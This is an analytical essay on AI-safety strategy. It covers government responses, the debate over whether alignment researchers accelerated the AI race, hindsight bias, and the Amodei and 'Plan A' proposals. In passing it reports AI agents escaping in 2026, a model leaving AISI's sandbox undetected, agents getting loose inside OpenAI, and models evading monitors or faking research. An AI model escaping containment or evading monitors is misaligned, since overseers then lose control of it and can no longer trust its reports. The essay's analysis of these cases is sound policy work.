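Governments responded to ChatGPT within a year, which suggests that people worried about AI should have approached them sooner. The British strategy of 2021 shows that at least one government was willing to listen before ChatGPT. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever proposals are ready. The threshold in Biden's order had appeared in a research paper three months earlier, and advocates might have got more proposals adopted if they had prepared more.

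In 2016 the White House considered the argument about the risk from advanced AI and set it aside. Thousands of researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter the year before, but no government had passed a law because of it. In 2018, campaigners would have had little evidence to show a sceptical minister beyond a program that played Go.

Persuading the public before ChatGPT would probably have been slow. Preparation was more clearly neglected. Advocates could have drafted laws and trained civil servants before anyone was interested, and been ready when interest came. Grace's list of ways to slow AI included writing precautions in advance for well-defined situations. That would have required few resources and been useful even if governments took another ten years to notice the risk.

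### How much restraint has the attention produced?

Governments have done very little to restrain AI developers, if restraint means making them stop. No government is known to have blocked or delayed a training run because the developer might lose control of the resulting model. American state AI laws mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents. In November, Anthropic voluntarily put off training its next model.

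The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. The Commission cannot stop an American company from training such a model in the United States, but few companies would want to lose European customers, so the threat of withdrawal could affect what they build.

Governments could also monitor AI development more easily than Bostrom foresaw. He had expected AI research to be harder to monitor than projects that need a lot of equipment, because it "requires only a personal computer". Leading models turned out to need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so difficulty in finding the developers cannot be the main reason for the lack of restraint.

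The record fits Yudkowsky's central point fairly well. ChatGPT made it respectable to talk about extinction, which is part of what an alarm does, but governments and experts still disagree about whether the danger is real and close. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 did not settle this, because some researchers treated them as proof of danger and others could treat them as failures that developers had caught.

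### Did attention feed national rivalry?

Ngo thinks that getting governments' attention may do harm. In *What just happened?*, he describes how people worried about AI tried to win over Silicon Valley, then machine-learning researchers, then the US government. He expects four current strategies to repeat past mistakes, including the effort to make the government take AGI much more seriously. He thinks politics is so adversarial that most attempts to govern AI are prone to backfire, and that even a pause could do harm if officials designed it badly. The only political goal he considers reliable is justified trust between the main actors, such as the United States and China.

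Considerable evidence supports Ngo's view. American officials who became convinced that AI would be powerful mostly concluded that America had to have it first. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the race would intensify as the two countries came closer to AGI. By November 2026, the Commerce Department was saying that its new chip rule was about "American Super Intelligence Technology". Officials who use that phrase are aware of superintelligence but may see it mainly as property to protect.

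But the first large export controls came in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and the official reasons for them were mainly military. American leaders would probably have seen AI as part of their rivalry with China even if no safety researcher had spoken to them. Ngo also expects too much from trust. A developer that does not care about the danger will not join an agreement between those who do, and only a government can make it comply. Advocates have more control over which danger they emphasise. If they tell officials only that AI will be decisive, they give them every reason to hurry. Adding that nobody can yet control it gives officials some reason to talk to the other side.

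### Which claims stand

The first claim is false. Governments had noticed the risk by the end of 2023, before AGI had arrived, so plans could no longer rely on them to remain unaware.

Government specialists have not ignored the risk, but it is not yet settled whether the people they advise will. Scientists at Britain's AI Security Institute study in detail how models evade their monitors. US Vice President JD Vance has read a scenario about losing control of AI, and China's leaders speak of keeping AI under human control, but both governments still act mainly as if the other country's AI were the greater danger.

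The prediction that governments would ignore the risk until too late is false as stated, because governments have passed laws, set up institutes and restricted chip exports. But a narrower prediction has held up so far, that no government would stop a developer from building a more capable model because of the risk of losing control of it.

Only later events can settle the fourth claim, that governments would act too late. As a fallback, MIRI asks governments for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if they later decide they must. If the United States or China built one and used it on a leading developer before a disaster, the claim would look wrong. A written agreement between the two countries, with inspections that each side trusted, would also count strongly against it. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027,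 as some forecasters expect, and governments still have neither an off switch nor an agreement, Dai's prediction of a last-minute scramble will look like the best forecast made in 2013. The UN's deadline for a framework is November 2027.

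## Whether the plans sped up the race they were meant to make safe

People who feared advanced AI helped start all three of the companies now closest to building it. Shane Legg gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI because they did not want Google to build advanced AI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Some people in the field now think their community did more to hasten dangerous AI than to make it safe.

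Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, made this case in a series of posts in 2026. He writes that alignment researchers meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI can do), but mostly did the reverse. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". In *What just happened?*, he argues that people with this tendency "can't be trusted with great power", and neither can a community that does not hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

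Ngo thinks people can pessimize by deciding that something is inevitable, concluding that joining in makes no difference, and ending up among the main people bringing it about. His central example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk. Another is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The grant looked marginal because it was 3% of the $1 billion donors had pledged, but donors eventually gave only about $133 million, so it made up more than a fifth of the total.

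Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that MIRI's plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race, and made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money.

### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

Dai notes that Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for his book *The Infinity Machine*, writes that the endorsement meant a lot because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to Thiel before. But it was Thiel's partner Luke Nosek who pushed their fund's first investment through. The introduction probably helped DeepMind get money sooner, but the evidence that DeepMind would have failed without it is much weaker.

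Steven Byrnes, replying to Dai, distinguished MIRI's attempts to build AI from its warnings about AI. He doubted that the attempts had sped up the race much. Demis Hassabis probably did not found DeepMind to beat MIRI, since he had little reason to expect MIRI to build anything powerful, and DeepMind used quite different methods. Byrnes thought the warnings probably did bring AGI closer, but that they also created the field of alignment. (The talk in 2000 was neither an attempt to build AI nor a warning, because Yudkowsky did not yet think AI was dangerous.) Dai himself had suggested in 2004 that MIRI put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI, so his alternative might have attracted some of the same rivals.

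The founders' emails make the link from DeepMind to OpenAI clearer. But the founders feared Hassabis's power as well as an accident, so Musk might have wanted a rival laboratory even if nobody had told him about alignment.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Around 2018, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind each had a proposal for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. They first worked on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. This work began with agents learning simple behaviour in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions.

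John Schulman's team at OpenAI built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman describing it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, though a colleague recalls telling everyone involved that it was a bad one. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

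Christiano thinks human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's impact. He argues that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. Ngo responds with OpenAI's own finding that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion that had been trained by imitation. But OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those same raters, and Ngo concedes in the comments that accounting for this could greatly reduce the effect.

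Hassabis is a better witness, since he ran a rival laboratory and had expected the method to fail. He said of Sparrow, DeepMind's own chatbot trained on human feedback, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." So alignment researchers very likely did supply something ChatGPT needed, but it does not follow that they should have known better. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised one of the early papers for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

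### Safety as a reason to build bigger models

Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, also pushed to scale up its language models, from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving agreed that safety research needed stronger models. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy internally. Ngo also criticised Amodei for publishing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which alerted many academics to the possibility of AGI. Ngo withdrew this criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed releasing it.

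At DeepMind, the few people who took AGI seriously were mostly training agents in simulated worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. Then Irving moved there from OpenAI. According to Mallaby, he warned his new colleagues that a race had begun and that they were behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow. This is the clearest case of an alignment researcher spreading the race from one company to another, though OpenAI published GPT-3 that same year, and DeepMind would surely have noticed it even without Irving.

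Some researchers argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's agents, which learned by trial and error. Ngo doubts their sincerity, because alignment researchers at all three companies then added trial-and-error learning to the language models. The argument suited people who wanted to build language models, but it may still be right.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet. Anthropic had to invent one to have something to align, and that assistant was the predecessor of Claude.

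Anthropic did not start the AI boom, but it is now among the leading developers and clearly intensifies the competition. By Amodei's account, it had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back because it feared accelerating the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. One of his readers wished Anthropic had released the chatbot, so that Claude would have won the users who never try a second one. Another thought a release would have given Anthropic more influence with the public, but left open whether that would have been better for the world. Ngo's more serious criticism is that Amodei's years of racing on OpenAI's behalf did much to create the problem that Anthropic says it is racing to solve.

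### The overhang argument

An overhang is an unused stock of something that would make AI more powerful, such as chips that developers could buy but haven't. Some alignment researchers argued that it was safer to use up such stocks early. Suppose the largest training run so far has cost $10 million, and companies could afford to spend $10 billion. Whoever discovers that bigger runs work can quickly scale up a thousandfold. If someone has already spent $1 billion on a run, only a tenfold increase is left. Christiano made this argument against holding back. He thought a world where the decisive training runs cost $10 billion would be significantly better than one where they cost $1 billion.

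People had discussed overhangs since at least 2008, but at first only as a background worry. The argument for speeding up progress to reduce a future overhang appealed to people who thought the last months before dangerous AI would be worth more than the years before them, because researchers could then study nearly dangerous systems and governments would be paying attention. It also let them do exciting and prestigious work with a clear conscience, and Ngo suspects this mattered more. He remembers Altman making the argument in 2022 or 2023. Ngo took it at face value until Altman set out to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock of chips he had said he wanted to use up.

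Ngo gives several reasons why the argument no longer holds:

- Something has to stay scarce for it to work, but safety advocates found reasons to speed up nearly everything. Some worked on getting American visas for AI researchers. The investment firm Situational Awareness, whose founder had been on OpenAI's superalignment team, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.
- Success with AI paid for more hardware. AI investment made up 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the early models helped to refill the stock they were supposed to drain.
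- Many safety researchers now think AI could soon improve itself very fast through better software alone. If so, the work that was meant to use up spare hardware has brought that moment closer.

Several commenters replied that Ngo had misunderstood. They said everyone agreed that early work would bring dangerous AI sooner, but the claim was that progress would be slower at each level of capability, because AI would reach that level when there were fewer chips in the world. This is a good answer to Ngo's last point, since self-improving software also runs faster on more hardware.

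But if early work moves the start of self-improvement from 2034 to 2030 and stretches the final climb from six months to a year, it trades four years of ordinary preparation for six more months of the most valuable kind, and that trade needs justifying. Early work also gains nothing if the climb happens while companies are buying chips faster than ever, which one commenter thought most likely. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defended much else, said the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

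### The case for the defence

Capabilities are easier to advance than alignment, because anyone can see whether a model writes better code, but nobody knows how to check that it would stay safe once it was smarter than its examiners. A community that divided its effort evenly between the two would therefore still have made most of its progress on capabilities. A convincing warning that AGI is possible will also always reach some people who want to build it. Byrnes accepts this because he thinks it is by default good to tell people if their lives are at risk.

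Others would also have made the same advances. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and counted seven on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. A group that small could hardly have set the pace of the whole field through its own work. Ngo replies that headcounts are misleading because these were nearly the only people who took AGI seriously enough to bet on it. He accepts, though, that language models would have arrived without OpenAI as computing got cheaper. One of his critics put the acceleration at two to four years at most.

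Marks agrees that alignment work made AI easier to sell. He thinks this was unavoidable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems. But he disputes that the benefits were close to nothing. He argues that today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, that they write out reasoning people can read, and that they are somewhat useful for tasks without checkable answers, including safety research. Ngo attributes most of this to luck.

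Another commenter objected to Marks that companies can't easily sell a badly behaved model, so they would have fixed the obvious faults anyway, and that fixing them early gained no extra time. Marks himself drew a comparison with an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison and asked Marks to imagine that most of the peace movement of 1905 had taken that job.

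Much of the dispute depends on what one compares the present with. If nobody had ever worried about AI, today's models would probably be no better aligned, and perhaps worse. "Pessimization" is the wrong word on that comparison, as one of Ngo's readers pointed out. But if the same people had worried and refused to build frontier models, many of those now improving Claude might instead have been studying how to control such models. The charge is plausible on that comparison, and it is strongest against Anthropic, which employs far more people on capabilities than on safety.

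### What evidence could separate the two sides

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had similar chatbots in 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems that none of them sped up the development of chatbots by much, because the three projects were not fully independent. Alignment researchers were central to all of them, and Irving had worked at two of the companies. The researchers on each project could say that someone else would do the work anyway, but they were referring to friends who could give the same excuse.

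Laboratories with few such people are a fairer test. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design all these models use, in 2017. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, three months before OpenAI published GPT-3, which was ten times larger. Huawei had a model slightly larger than GPT-3 by April 2021, though it had GPT-3 to copy. This suggests that OpenAI's work brought large models forward by a year or two rather than by a decade.

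The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Google trained its chatbot LaMDA, announced in May 2021, without reinforcement learning, as Christiano's argument would predict. But Google did not release LaMDA to the public, and few people kept using the chatbot Meta released in August 2022. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT may have accelerated the race more than any of the research behind it.

Ideas that people kept to themselves provide another test, though such cases are hard to collect. An independent researcher known as Janus noticed that models do better when they reason step by step in writing, but did not publicise it. This was more than a year before the technique became common practice. Someone who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same technique now doubts that it made any difference. Others found it anyway, so silence about a single idea probably delays its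 spread by a year at best. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed similar ideas in early 2023 and chose not to write them up. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

The most useful evidence would be internal records of why each company decided to spend more. OpenAI's came out partly because Musk sued, but no comparable records have come out for DeepMind or Anthropic. Ngo relies heavily on his memory and on what former colleagues have told him. His case would be considerably weaker if records showed that DeepMind planned a large language model before Irving arrived, and stronger if they showed that Google's budgets jumped only after ChatGPT's release.

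## How to judge a plan afterwards, and what that means for current plans

Ngo and his critics are using what they know in 2026 to judge decisions made between about 2015 and 2020. People find it hard to put such knowledge aside, even when they try.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the war ended, and four others each read a different ending, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff later asked students to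 answer as if they had not known the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

People also think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated this decision higher when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died. The operation was a good bet whether or not he survived, because a 92% chance of 15 more years is worth 13.8 years on average, against 10 without it. The students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings,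 even though it had.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. In the October 2013 transcript, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that neural networks were better than he thought, so Yudkowsky could have rated them more highly at the time. Wei Dai's case against the Friendly AI plan mostly meets the same standard, since it uses MIRI's own description of what MIRI intended to do.

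### How much a failure proves

Suppose a planner gives a plan a 10% chance of working, a critic gives it 1%, and it fails. The failure had a probability of 0.90 if the planner was right and 0.99 if the critic was right, so it favours the critic by 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now think there is a 52% chance that the critic is. It would take about 24 such independent failures to favour the critic by ten to one, while a single success would favour the planner by that much.

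Several failures together can be stronger evidence than one. If seven independent plans each had a 30% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. If each had a 3% chance, it is 0.97⁷, or about 0.81. Seven failures would therefore be strong evidence that the planners were too hopeful.

But the calculation is valid only if the plans are independent. Suppose instead that all seven depend on one assumption, and that each has a 90% chance of success if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't. Each plan still has a 30% chance overall if the assumption has a one-in-three chance of holding, and 3% if it has a one-in-thirty chance.

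| What failed | Probability if each plan had a 30% chance | Probability if each plan had a 3% chance | How far the result favours 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Seven independent plans | 0.08 | 0.81 | 9.8 to 1 |
| Seven plans with one shared assumption | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.45 to 1 |

If seven plans rest on the same assumption and all fail, their failures provide hardly more evidence than one. Five of the seven plans in this history (OpenAI's founding plan, the Asilomar principles, the cooperation proposals, the Windfall Clause and superalignment) relied on a developer keeping a promise that required sacrifice once competition became fierce. Their disappointments are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Governing AI through compute did not need such promises, and governments have acted on it more than on any of the others.

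### Other ways to misjudge a plan

People still disagree about whether worried researchers sped up the AI race, partly because nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had not been founded in 2015. A critic who says a plan did harm should at least say what would have happened without it.

Some promises, such as the Asilomar principle on shared prosperity, are too vague to break, so they should not count as successes just because they haven't failed.

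Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Anthropic has used filters since May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. If nobody makes such a weapon with AI in the next ten years, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether the filters worked or the danger was exaggerated.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI has never come into force, so OpenAI has neither kept nor broken it. For now, readers can judge it only by how clearly OpenAI worded the condition that triggers it and by who decides whether that condition has been met.

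When OpenAI broke up its superalignment team in May 2024, the team's plan seemed to be over, three years before its deadline. AI has since begun to do useful alignment research, as the plan predicted, so anyone who dismissed the whole plan in 2024 would have been wrong about that forecast.

Readers also tend to lower their opinion of a forecaster after a wrong prediction but not raise it after a correct one. On the same day in October 2013, Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks and right that researchers would use algorithms they couldn't understand, and both statements are evidence about his judgement.

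### Checking the assumptions

Dewar's assumption-based planning, a method from RAND, avoids many of these problems because the planner chooses signposts, shaping actions and hedges before anyone knows the outcome.

The superalignment team could have used assumption-based planning in July 2023. Its plan depended on OpenAI giving it scarce chips, an assumption that was vulnerable to commercial pressure. The team's share of OpenAI's compute, published every quarter, would have been a good signpost of whether the assumption still held. To make the assumption more likely to hold, the team could have gotten a written definition of the promised 20% of compute. As a hedge, it could have arranged to rent chips elsewhere if managers refused its requests.

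A threshold is useful only if somebody has decided what to do when it is met. Anthropic met its threshold for faster AI progress in November 2026, and anyone who expected it to halt then was assuming a decision that it had not made.

### Whether a plan fails gracefully

A planner can do all this and still be wrong, so the state of the world after a plan fails also matters. In an online discussion of MIRI, Wei Dai thought Richard Ngo was too easy on the organisation, which had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan was at least of a kind that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to develop a theory of how agents reason, whereas other organisations spent money and compute on systems they did not understand. If MIRI never found the theory, little would have changed, and if it did, it would have understood the problem much better and could have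 reconsidered the rest of the plan.

Dai asked what would have happened if MIRI had found the theory. A small group that might have made hidden mistakes would then have been close to building a Friendly AI, and he doubted the group would have stopped to think. A former MIRI researcher had told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI.

Another participant objected that a theory as powerful as the one Ngo hoped for would help people build AI as well as align it. Ngo said he had intuitions about why it would help alignment more, but conceded that he still had to explain them.

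Ngo is right about how MIRI's plan actually failed. The research cost a few million dollars a year and left behind no dangerous AI. But Dai's question is a good one, because a plan that is safe to abandon at the start can be dangerous to abandon halfway. OpenAI's founding plan failed at an early stage with a worse result. When donations could no longer pay for frontier research, its leaders had a laboratory that investors wanted to fund, and OpenAI became another company competing to build advanced AI.

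### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive published his current plan on 30 November 2026, two months after his first call for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for an American law with five elements:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the models.
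- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The pace of frontier development depends on safety, so that a model past certain levels of capability needs better safety and security to match.

Amodei wants the law to be a minimum. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

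Anthropic has also begun to act without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future ones.

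| Load-bearing assumption | Earlier plan that shared it | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can make the risks very small without many years of delay | Superalignment | January comes and Anthropic still can't show outside evaluators that its alignment and security have improved |
| Rivals copy good practice | Asilomar principles, responsible scaling policies | No other leading developer adopts a waiting period before Anthropic's next model comes out |
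| Congress acts in time | Early compute proposals | Congress has passed no such law when AI begins to match the best human researchers |
| America can afford to use up some of its lead over China | Chip export controls | The best Chinese models come within three months of the best American ones |

Much of the disagreement is about the first assumption. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and calls the view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also disagree. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

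Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is another conditional promise, and he doesn't say what evidence would trigger it. Anthropic withdrew a more specific promise in February. Amodei could make the new one more credible by naming a result that would change his mind, such as a certain kind of deception that survives every attempt to remove it.

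The second assumption is what Amodei calls the race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. The early signs are poor. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before the essay came out.

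Even Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes this as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei answers that the 14-day wait is an experiment and that Anthropic may extend it. He can also point out that caution has not yet been expensive. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in Anthropic, which had just gone public, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

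According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. The group thinks the waiting periods would matter more than the training delay if companies kept to them throughout AI's rise to superhuman ability.

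| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, from people who want a much longer pause. Even if the estimates are right, an effect of only a few days would not make the delay a failure, because its stated purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. A fair test is whether Anthropic meets a standard in January that it did not meet in November. Outsiders may find it hard to check even whether the delay is real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. Another replied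 that somebody inside would expose a fake pause.

Whether Congress acts may become clearer in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have called for a bill. The White House may still resist. Amodei does not expect politics to move quickly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking walking tree.

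Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China did not slow down too, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between about 30% and 80% of that lead. Amodei would answer that export controls can preserve the lead and that America has time for reasonable precautions. That lead may be enough for one short delay, but not for the years of delay that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why the AI Futures Project wants an agreement with China.

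If Congress never acts, some of the plan's benefits will remain, including better security and outside evaluators at Anthropic. But Anthropic will still be leading a race that its own success has sped up. Amodei would say that otherwise a less careful company would be leading it. OpenAI was founded on the same reasoning, so that argument needs more evidence than the good intentions of the people in charge.

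### Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan written as a story about the years to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "Plan A" because it is what they think should happen, not what they predict. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a plan in which two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts, and spend several years using it to solve alignment before going further.

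| Load-bearing assumption | Earlier plan that shared it | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Washington seeks a deal and offers terms that Beijing will accept | MIRI's campaign for a halt | After the next serious AI incident, Washington tightens export controls but proposes no inspections |
| Inspectors can find nearly all the chips | Shavit's verification scheme | China makes large numbers of AI chips that no foreign company can count |
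| Dangerous AI goes on needing a great many chips | Early compute proposals | A small laboratory matches a leading model with a hundredth of the compute |
| People can control expert-level AI well enough to use it for alignment research | Superalignment | Models escape from well-secured test environments, or fake their research without anyone noticing |

The first assumption is the weakest. The story takes half of it for granted by having America choose well every time, but China's behavior has to be believable. Alexander says the authors expect China to agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept America's lead would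 look to Beijing like containment.

The plan's likely defence is that a frightened government will accept terms that a confident one would refuse. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. The compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, which researchers had already proposed, supports this view. But a president can accept a reporting threshold far more easily than Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

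The two assumptions about chips depend on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose China hides the 1.5% of the world's chips that inspectors can't find. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, the same performance would need only about 1.6% as much compute. At that rate, the hidden chips could do in 2030 roughly what all the world's chips can do now.

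The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This longer estimate is defensible because the open projects would also be improving and Plan A deliberately slows the search for better algorithms. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought the slowdown would be too weak without a ban on sharing new discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stricter measures if they had political support.

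Plan A would make all AI research public, which resembles OpenAI's founding plan. Alexander criticized that plan in 2015 because an amoral researcher could download whatever a good one published. His support for Plan A is consistent with that objection if governments control the chips, because the download would then be much less useful to the amoral researcher. If governments lose track of the chips, the objection applies again.

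The assumption about controlling AI is already in some doubt, given how often a recent model escaped AISI's weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm. A defender of Plan A could answer that its data centres would be far more secure, and that without a race nobody would need to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Plan A also gives researchers years to catch mistakes, which the superalignment team never had.

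*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is easier to check than most of the earlier plans. The AI Futures Project publishes separate papers on its assumptions and on how its deal might decline. Larsen argues that a plan written as a concrete story is more likely to reveal its own contradictions than an abstract one. The detail also guarantees that events will contradict the story somewhere, so a missed date should count against the plan only if an assumption depended on that date.

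Some sceptics have also said in advance what would change their position. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who doubts that AI will take off, promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or posed a proven security threat much worse than those so far. An agent that broke out and secretly copied itself to another system would count as such a threat. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI that summer met at least part of the last condition. More people on both sides should make such promises, because they are hard to reinterpret afterwards.

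How much damage Plan A's failure would do depends on when it failed. If China refused to negotiate, America would have lost some of its lead during the attempt, and Lifland says it should then resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. A collapse in the mid-2030s would be much worse, because by then dozens of companies would have reached the frontier with the help of published research, and they would have far more chips than today. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the danger.

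The plan assumes that any such deal will eventually break down. Arms-control treaties are the precedent, and Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The aim is therefore to solve alignment before the deal ends, so the pace of alignment research is the most important thing to watch once a deal is in force. If the research falls behind schedule, the two governments will have to choose between extending a strained agreement and raising the ceiling before they know how to do so safely.
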